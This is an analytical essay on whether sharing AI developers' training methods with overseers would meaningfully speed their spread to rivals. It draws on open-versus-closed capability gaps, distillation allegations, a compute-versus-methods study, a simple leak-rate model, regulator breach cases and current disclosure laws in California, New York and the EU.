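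Company records show when each developer first tried a method. An overseer with confidential access to several companies' records could compare these dates and settle much of the question of how fast methods have spread. No overseer currently has that access, partly because the companies expect their methods would leak.

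## What the gap between open and closed models shows

Without those records, people who think that methods spread fast usually cite public estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 fall between three and seven months. These estimates measure only what the models can do, so a short gap doesn't show that rivals have learned how the leading developer trained its model. A rival can reach the same score with other methods, with far fewer chips, or by training its model on the leader's answers.

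### Turning scores into months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the time from the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well to the day the developer released the open model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

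This calculation doesn't use the number of points between two models. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which put Kimi 31 points behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 45 points and 177 days behind. Ergo's deficit was about 1.5 times Kimi's in points but nearly twice Kimi's in days, because closed models had not improved at a steady pace. When a closed developer releases a much better model, the gap in points jumps at once, while the gap in time stays the same that day and then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives.

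The research organisation Epoch AI averages over these ups and downs, using an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In October 2025 it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score. The average since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI rounded the average to three months in its headline.

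In May 2026 Epoch AI reported an average gap of four months for the year so far, using a new method. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the method changed and the earlier figure had a wide interval around it.

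The size of the gap depends on what counts as "significantly better". Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly redrew its set of benchmark results many times and recalculated every score each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the redraws. That is a generous standard, and when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew from four months to six. The range of uncertainty for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap of eight points between the best open-weight and closed models.

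The choice of tests can matter even more. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which uses different benchmarks for each era of models, finds that the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3, in December 2024. So the lag behind GPT-4o was either ten weeks or seven months, depending on the benchmarks. A different index can also make the gap look smaller. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' main index and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, which was then at most two months old.

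Open-weight models also lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for the public tests. If so, the usual figures of three or four months are too low even for the gap in ability.

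The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and in simulated attacks on computer networks. Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Through most of 2025, it had measured gaps of six to ten months.

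CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Zhipu soon followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, reports a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

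| Source | What the tests cover | Models or period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
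| Raschka, December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

### Training on a rival's answers

A short capability gap need not mean a short diffusion lag, mainly because of distillation. Suppose a company finds a new way to train a model and puts the model on sale. A rival trains its own model on that model's answers, as Light-R1's developers did with R1's, and four months later the two models get the same scores. The capability gap is four months, but the rival still doesn't know the training method and may not learn it for years. When the first company uses the method again to train a better model, the rival has to wait for that model's answers too.

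In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of doing this on a very large scale. In February Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of the company's terms. In June it accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, as Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

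In September, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". OpenAI made its own allegation against Moonshot at the end of the month, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

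*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to learn from one another's models. It is therefore unclear whether the ministry denies that the companies distilled American models or only that they did anything wrong. Alibaba had not replied to Global Times when the newspaper published its article in June. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot has attributed the gains in an earlier model, Kimi K3, to original changes to the architecture rather than distillation. The American agencies also say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning abilities to train R1 and V3, although DeepSeek had earlier issued a denial about R1.

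None of these parties is neutral, and their statements conflict less than they seem to. Moonshot can't have learned its architecture from Claude's answers, because a model's answers don't show how its layers are arranged. But a company can design its own architecture and still train the model partly on a rival's output. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use on their own models.

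The allegations also don't show how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry. Sixteen million exchanges might account for most of a model's ability or very little of it, depending on what the companies asked and what else they trained on.

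If distillation were keeping the gap short, the gap should widen when American companies get better at preventing it. 佘 reports that they strengthened their defences in the months before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, and offers the model as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese developers merely distil. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. This is some evidence that Moonshot has strong methods of its own, but it comes from only one pair of models. Moonshot could also have used answers it had collected earlier, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences worked.

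### Fewer chips and hidden models

A shortage of computing power, by contrast, widens the gap. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, which has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A Chinese company with a complete copy of an American recipe but a tenth of the chips would still train a weaker model. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the company had not learned the methods. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert considers the long-term contest between open and closed models more a question of economics than of ability.

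A company can even be behind in scores and ahead in methods. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for Kimi and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. If both estimates are about right, Moonshot matched Grok within seven months using about 1/86 of the computation. It must have had much more efficient methods than xAI's, a lot of help from distillation, or both, but we can't tell which from the seven-month gap.

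Part of the lead is also hidden because companies keep some models to themselves. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, but gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhipu's model had similarly strong abilities five months later. Measuring the gap from a general release would have missed some or all of those five months.

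Zhipu can't easily have distilled a model it wasn't allowed to use, but it could have distilled OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month and which anyone could buy access to. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 also made an unusually large jump in cyber ability. This weakens the case as evidence that Zhipu had good methods of its own.

Companies that release their weights also have private models. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it released the weights, and must have had the model even earlier. The published gap therefore leaves out only the difference between how long the two sides hold their models back. If both wait two months, the published gap is about right. It can be far too small if the leader waits much longer, as OpenAI did with its reasoning method.

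A developer also competes with other closed companies, which these figures don't cover. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, and that this was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Google could therefore have benefited from a leak for much of the year, whatever the best open-weight models could do.

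### Separating methods from computing power

To find out how much a company's methods contribute, researchers can compare models trained with the same amount of computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, do this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate one equation for all of them:

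Yᵢ = β₀ + β_c × log(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

- **Yᵢ** is model i's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Mertens and colleagues correct the score for lucky guesses and convert it into log-odds, the natural logarithm of y ÷ (1 − y), where y is the share of points earned. A score of 50% becomes 0, and 80% becomes about 1.4.
- **β₀** is a constant, the starting point from which the equation adds everything else.
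- **β_c × log(cᵢ)** is the effect of scale. The training computation, cᵢ, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times as much computation adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
- **δₜ** is shared progress. It captures how much better models of a given period do than those released up to September 2023 with the same computation.
- **νⱼ** is the company effect, or "secret sauce": how much better company j's models do than those of small developers, given the same computation and the same period.
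- **εᵢ** is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

The equation gives a rough estimate of how much having fewer chips lowers a model's score. If a model scores 80% and a rival copies its recipe exactly but has a tenth of the computation, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.60, a score of about 65%. That shortfall would look like a lag of many months, even though the two recipes are identical.

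Mertens and colleagues convert each effect into the extra computation that would have raised the score by the same amount, by dividing the effect by β_c (0.789) and raising 10 to the result. Shared progress between the first and last periods is 0.692, which gives a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer at the start would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much computation as one at the end to reach the same score. The estimate for the middle period, which ended in June 2024, is already 0.702, so the estimates show no further shared progress in the following nine months.

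By the same conversion, Microsoft's and Nvidia's models did as well as a small developer's would have done with about 61 times the computation. For DeepSeek, the factor is only 2.3. Models from the same company also vary widely. After allowing for company, period and scale, a model at the 90th percentile used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that may be luck, and some surely reflects different aims, since a company may tune one model for this kind of test and another for something else. Either way, knowing a company's usual methods doesn't guarantee a good model.

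At the frontier, scale matters most. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 85%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training computation. The log-odds rose by 2.5, which Mertens and colleagues divide into +2.9 from scale, +0.7 from shared progress, +0.3 from company effects and −1.3 from the individual models. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The last figure is negative because GPT-4.5 used its computation inefficiently by OpenAI's standards. Scale alone would have produced the entire improvement. They attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale, which they summarize as computation explaining 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

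Methods matter much more for models trained with little computation. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to the drop.

### What each side can take from the study

People who think recipes spread fast, or matter little, can cite the frontier result. If the best models owe most of their performance to scale, a rival would need the chips even if it stole a recipe, and with enough chips it could reach most of that performance without one. Mertens and colleagues think any company or country is unlikely to stay ahead for long without better access to computing power.

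Defenders of secrecy can cite the company effects, from which Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. The effects also suggest that a leak would most help a company that can't buy more chips, such as a Chinese one under American export controls, because a method that makes training ten times as efficient is worth about as much as ten times the chips.

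The frontier result is also weaker support for the diffusion argument than it seems. It shows that the best model of early 2025 was so much better than the best model of 2023 because developers used 5,000 times the computation. But a developer worried about a leak is comparing itself with a rival in the same month. That rival may have a similar number of chips, so methods could decide which of them is ahead. When Mertens and colleagues examine differences between models instead of growth over time, computation explains 32% of the variation among all 809 models, and company effects explain 14%. In narrower samples, the company share is as high as 34%.

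But a company effect includes more than the recipe. It also reflects the quality of the company's data, the skill of its engineers and its use of distillation, since Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the possible sources of an advantage. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model that marks the end of the 50-fold fall, by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the original into it. The study's computation figure for Minitron is too small to include training the larger model. So part of the method's apparent efficiency comes from the computation used to train that larger model, and a rival with Nvidia's instructions would still need a large model to start from.

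The results are least certain for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies whose secrets people argue about most. Their estimated effects are not statistically significant in the full sample. OpenAI's estimated advantage is roughly tenfold, but the data are also compatible with no advantage. These companies don't publish the size of their models or training data, so the study relies on an outside website's estimates for 16 models. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 models, DeepSeek V3 replaced GPT-4.5 as the best late model, and scale was still the largest contributor to progress at the frontier but no longer accounted for all of it.

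The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the data don't record how much computation they use while they reason. That excludes o1 and the training method whose spread has been easiest to follow. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models as a check, scale mattered less to progress at the frontier but was still the main factor. The data end in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so an equation that measures computation by parameters and training text may fit today's models less well.

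A single broad test can also miss secrets that matter for a particular ability. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress raised efficiency 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. Company effects played a somewhat larger part, and the spread between models from the same company was 186-fold. A company with a good method for teaching models mathematics could therefore have had more to protect than its MMLU-Pro score suggested.

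The diffusion argument depends on how long a company's advantage lasts, and even a perfect estimate of the advantage would not show that. The equation gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period. Suppose one company was ten times as efficient as small developers in 2023 but had lost its entire advantage by 2025 because its secrets spread, while another kept its secrets and was 3.2 times as efficient throughout. If each released as many models early as late, both would get the same company effect, because the equation averages logarithms and the average of log 10 and log 1 is about log 3.2. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a separate estimate for each company in each period, and Mertens and colleagues had too few models from each company to make those estimates.

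## How much a leak through an overseer would add

A training secret can get out before any overseer hears of it, because employees change jobs or talk too freely, spies copy files, and rivals have the same idea. Telling an overseer adds one more way for it to get out. The diffusion argument therefore depends on the added leak risk, which is the increase in the chance of a leak. With the same small added risk, a developer could lose a few days of exclusive use or a whole year, depending on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted.

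### A model with two leak rates

Suppose a secret escapes at a constant rate of *a* per year, counting independent discovery by a rival as well as leaks and theft. It then lasts 1/*a* years on average. An overseer who adds a leak rate of *b* cuts this to 1/(*a* + *b*) years.

The inputs here are illustrative, not measurements. Let b be 0.05, which means that the overseer would leak about once in 20 years.

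- If a = 2, the secret lasts six months on average without the overseer and about 5.9 months with one. The developer loses about four days.
- If a = 0.2, the secret lasts 60 months without the overseer and 48 with one. The developer loses a year.

The slow secret lasts ten times as long as the fast one but loses about 80 times as much time to leaks through the overseer, for two reasons. First, the overseer is more likely to leak it before it escapes some other way. The chance of this is b/(a + b), which is 2.4% for the fast secret and 20% for the slow one. Second, a leak cuts off more time, because the slow secret would have lasted another 60 months on average, compared with six for the fast one. Multiplying the chance by the time lost gives the same results as before, about four days for the fast secret (2.4% of six months) and a year for the slow one (20% of 60 months).

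So the diffusion argument holds only for methods that would soon have spread anyway, and a recipe is likely to also contain some that would have stayed secret for years. If a recipe has nine methods that spread fast and one that spreads slowly, the developer loses about 13.3 months of exclusive use in total by showing all ten to the overseer, and 12 of those months come from the slow method. Withholding that method would avoid about 90% of the loss.

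It is hard to tell which method that is. If the rumour Shlegeris heard is right, even OpenAI misjudged how secret its reasoning method was.

Real leak rates are probably not constant. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses a similar model and calls the process "memoryless", meaning that the chance of a leak next month doesn't depend on how long the secret has already lasted. But rivals may be closing in on a method, which would raise the rate over time. Or a secret may have lasted because it is unusually hard to find, which would suggest a lower rate.

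At the opposite extreme, a rival is certain to find the secret on a fixed date, L years away. The secret's average life with an overseer is then (1 − e^(−bL))/b. The loss is about two days for a secret that would have lasted six months, and about seven months for one that would have lasted 60 months. Both losses are roughly half the earlier ones, because a leak now comes, on average, about halfway through the time the secret would otherwise have lasted. The contrast between short-lived and long-lived secrets is as strong as before.

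### How leaky the companies already are

An overseer adds little to the risk of a leak if the company itself already leaks badly. If OpenAI's fourteen months of keeping its reasoning method secret were typical, *a* would be about 0.86, though the true figure is lower if many secrets have never come out.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated how many insiders are already leaking secrets. He guessed that about 1,000 employees of the leading American AI company had broad access to its newest secrets, and that the number would grow to about 2,000 through 2026. He assumed that 0.5% of them were leaking to China, as spies or under coercion, and that the share would peak at 1% in 2026, which gives about five people at first and 20 at the peak. He based the starting share on the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project.

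If Dean is right, one more reader in a regulator's office would barely change what China learns. But a spy who reports to Beijing doesn't help an American competitor, so a secret that is likely to reach China can still be unlikely to reach that competitor. Dean also made his guesses in April 2025, before most of the recent hiring of counterintelligence staff.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were similarly pessimistic. They thought even amateurs could feasibly exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, such as careless talk.

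Evidence from past scandals suggests that people can be quite good at keeping secrets. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) assumed that each person who knows a secret has a small, constant chance of revealing it. He estimated that chance from three scandals: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 250 in a million per person per year. If 2,000 people knew a secret, the yearly leak rate would be between 0.008 and 0.5, so the secret would last between two years and more than a century.

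These rates are almost certainly too low for AI companies. Grimes deliberately set them low, for instance by counting all 30,000 of the National Security Agency's staff as knowing about the surveillance. He also left out discovery by outsiders. Whistleblowers also risk their careers, while a researcher who brings a useful idea to a new employer is more likely to get a bonus.

Counting people is still useful for comparing an overseer with a company. Suppose officials are as likely to leak as employees. Telling 20 officials about a method then raises the rate at which people leak it by 1% if 2,000 employees already know it, but doubles the rate if only 20 do. Restricting a secret to a few employees therefore makes it last longer, but also means that each new reader raises the leak rate by a larger proportion.

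### Several overseers, and leaks to people without chips

If n overseers each add a rate of b, the average life falls to 1/(a + nb). With four overseers, such as a regulator, a government institute and two evaluation firms, and b = 0.05 for each, the fast secret lasts about 5.5 months on average instead of six. The slow secret's average life falls from 60 months to 48 with the first overseer, then to 40, 34 and 30. The first overseer shortens it by a year and the fourth by only about four months, because by then the secret can already leak in more ways and its average life is shorter.

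The formula assumes that the overseers' leaks are unrelated. If all four used the same software, one flaw could let an attacker into every office, so four overseers would be somewhat less than four times as risky as one. If they also passed documents to one another, there could be well over four copies.

Some leaks do little harm because they reach people who lack the means to use them. If only a quarter of an overseer's leaks reach a capable rival, the effective rate falls from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the slow secret lasts about 56 months instead of 48. But employees' leaks can also reach people who can't use them, so applying the discount only to overseers makes them look safer than they are.

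The AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown relies partly on this discount. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave a covert project with stolen methods but little hardware. A reply in *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion, likewise says that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't. Yet the discussion also gives a median estimate that a covert project would have the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. A project with that much hardware could make good use of a leak.

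The rivals that developers worry about today already have chips, so limited access to chips would reduce a leak's value to them only slightly. A shortage may even make a leak more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek competed with leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation, at least partly because of better algorithms.

### What the AI Futures Project's guesses imply

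The AI Futures Project has guessed what share of algorithmic progress would leak under three of its four transparency regimes. The shares are 67% if the public can see the research, 47% if auditors and researchers work on site but may go home, and 14% if nobody may leave or pass information out. No similar guess exists for the way companies work now, so these numbers don't directly show how much an overseer would add to what already leaks.

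The differences between regimes are more useful. Moving from on-site audits to publication adds 20 percentage points (from 47% to 67%), so about 70% of what publication would give away would leak even without it. That supports the diffusion argument, at least where the recipients are covert government-backed projects.

Moving from strict isolation to on-site audits adds 33 points, but the auditors don't account for all of them. The project expects most leaks to come through researchers who come and go. Researchers at AI companies already go home every evening, so most of the 33 points probably come from a leak that exists today.

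The project calls its guesses very rough, says its members are not security experts, and would welcome forecasts from people who are. It would also like those forecasts to include the period over which methods leak, which its guesses leave out. The effect of an overseer depends heavily on that period. If 47% of methods leaked within one year, the constant rate would be about 0.63, and an overseer with b = 0.05 would shorten the expected time each method stays secret by about six weeks. If the same share took five years to leak, the rate would be about 0.13, and the overseer would shorten that time by more than two years.

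### Breaches at regulators

Regulators in other industries have long held companies' secrets, and their record gives some idea of b. The best-known recent failure was at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union. In December 2020 EMA disclosed that hackers had broken in while it was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech said the hackers had accessed documents from their application for approval, according to a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *EMA*.

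EMA found that the hackers had got into only one IT application, where they mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. EMA confirmed that companies' documents then appeared on the internet. Internal emails from November also appeared, and the hackers had altered some of them in a way that EMA said could undermine trust in vaccines. Reuters' *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021) cites a Dutch newspaper's report that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies were behind the attacks.

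The timing of the theft is worrying because the hackers struck when the files were among the most valuable in the world. A breach rate averaged over quiet years would have understated the danger. An overseer that held several AI companies' training recipes would be a similarly attractive target. But it isn't clear that any competitor gained from the theft. Anyone copying the vaccines would also have needed a factory and skilled staff.

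A second case turned out better. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to part of the system that chemical plants used to send the US government their security plans and details of their dangerous chemicals. The system belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other organizations on how to avoid such attacks. CISA (2024) told the companies that the intruder had installed a hidden control program on a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the device or taken any data. CISA had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

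Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA still could not rule out theft and notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people. So even when an overseer's defences work, a company may never be certain that its secrets are safe.

CISA also held a lot of material that could leak, because companies had been submitting it since June 2007. In the model, if an overseer reads about the slow secret for one month and keeps no copy, the developer loses about a week of exclusive use, compared with a year if the overseer holds it indefinitely. An overseer can give up its files after a month, but the people who read them may still remember what they learned.

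Officials can also leak by accident. *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines* describes how Belgium's budget state secretary tweeted the confidential prices the European Commission had negotiated for vaccines. She quickly deleted the tweet, but the prices were already public. The Commission was a buyer here, not an overseer. But it was negotiating for 27 member states, and a secret a company shares with one public body may have to pass through many others.

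It is harder to document cases where an overseer kept secrets safe for a long time, because kept secrets rarely make the news. A possible example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check that chemical companies comply with the treaty against such weapons. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that they had completed 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015. The organisation has a commission to settle disputes about breaches of confidentiality. Melono (2024) told the commission's members, in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, that they would practise on a mock case and were well equipped to act "if called upon".

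A commission that has to rehearse with invented disputes probably handles few real ones. But the small number of disputes is weak evidence that inspectors keep secrets safe, because a company may not notice a careful theft, and one that suspects a leak may not be able to trace it to an inspector.

The CISA case allows a rough estimate of how often an overseer leaks. Its database had been collecting submissions for about 16.5 years when the intruder got in. If the intruder stole something, that is one leak in 16.5 years, or about 0.06 a year. If not, the database has no recorded leaks, but that is weak evidence that leaks are rare, because an overseer with a true rate of 0.18 leaks a year would still have a 5% chance of going 16.5 years without one.

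So 0.05 is a reasonable guess for b, but a rate several times higher or lower would also fit the evidence. The figures below show how many days or months of exclusive use the developer loses for each combination.

| Average life of the secret without an overseer | b = 0.01 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 day | 4 days | 17 days |
| 14 months | 5 days | 23 days | 2.6 months |
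| 60 months | 2.9 months | 12 months | 30 months |

The developer loses less than three weeks of secrecy on a secret that would last six months, even with a very leaky overseer, but almost three months on one that would last five years, even with an overseer who would leak only once a century. How long the secret would last therefore matters more than exactly how secure the overseer is, although good security still matters a lot for long-lasting secrets.

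The EMA and CISA cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they probably make regulators look worse than they typically are, though undetected thefts have the opposite effect. AI overseers may also differ from both agencies. A small evaluation firm has fewer people who could leak, but it may have less money for security, and its staff are more likely to move to an AI company later.

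### What a month is worth

The model measures losses in months, but the value of a month varies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, or just under 10% a month. A rival whose methods are a month out of date could therefore make up for it with about 10% more computation. On a billion-dollar training run, that would cost roughly $100 million, a large sum but within reach of a company that can afford the run.

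This is the loss from being a month behind on everything. A month's exclusive use of a single method is usually worth less, unless it is one of the rare methods that halve the cost of training. In a close commercial race, where open-weight models trail by a few months and the leading companies keep overtaking one another, the next release can erase a month's advantage. A month can also decide who has the best model, but the winner may not keep that position for long.

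A month could be worth far more if AI systems took over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power. The two main obstacles it considers are that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that each new generation of models can take months to train. It finds plausible ways around both, such as algorithms that make experiments and training runs more efficient.

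*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It concludes that existing evidence can't settle the disagreement, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

Shlegeris expects insiders' information advantage to shrink at first, but thinks it could later become much larger if AI speeds up research and one company pulls clearly ahead. He adds that companies are selling more finished products, such as research and coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying model. Secrets might then last longer at a time when each month of secrecy is more valuable.

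Whether this makes an overseer's leak more harmful depends on who speeds up. If research becomes ten times as fast at only one company, the developer still loses 12 months when the slow secret leaks, but each is worth ten of today's, so the loss is equivalent to 120 months now. The real loss would be smaller, because a company working so quickly would soon replace the secret with something better. If every company speeds up tenfold, rivals find the secret ten times as soon. The loss then falls to about four days, worth about a month and a half at today's pace, which is much less than the year the developer would lose now.

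The second calculation is too optimistic about leaks, since employees wouldn't change jobs ten times as often. Still, a general speed-up could make secrets less worth protecting, while a speed-up at one company would make a leak from its overseer extremely damaging. Rivals would also be under much more pressure to steal the secret, so b would probably rise just when a leak would do the most damage.

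Companies know much more than outsiders about how much AI is speeding up their research. CSET thinks well-designed transparency could provide better evidence of this. An overseer may therefore need some access to a company's research before anyone can say how much harm a leak through the overseer would do.

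## What follows for disclosure rules

Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires developers to show anyone their training recipes. The European Union's rules come closer, while the White House relies on auditors that the companies hire. None of these rules sets a deadline for developers to publish methods they once withheld.

### The rules in December 2026

California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a developer must publish a framework on ten topics, including how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results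 and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not include training methods among the required topics.

The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. It must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send that text to anyone.

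A method that becomes generally known is no longer a trade secret, so its protection can lapse. But the developer has no duty to check whether an old redaction is still necessary, or to reissue the document if it isn't. After five years the developer may delete the full text, so a redaction can be permanent. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls about 180-fold in those five years, and few training secrets would still be worth hiding.

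SB 53 also requires some confidential reporting. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports. Andrea Martinez, writing for a law review, points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. This hardly exposes the developer's methods, because the developer writes the summary and can leave them out. The law sets no date when the summaries stop being confidential.

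New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same redaction clause as California's, including the five-year period, so protection lasts just as long. But New York's new AI office may adopt rules that require further reporting or publication if this would help safety and transparency, so it could probably ask about training without a new law. Enforcement is weaker. A developer that fails to publish a compliant document risks a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after, which is little compared with the $100 million that Dario Amodei thinks a single secret can be worth.

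The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, includes a documentation form that comes much closer to disclosing the training recipe. It has entries for the model's architecture, the main stages of training, and the key design choices and the reasons for them. The EU's AI Office and national authorities see these entries only if they request them. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets, request only what they strictly need, and delete data they no longer need. The article sets no end date for this protection, so a secret stays protected for as long as it qualifies as one.

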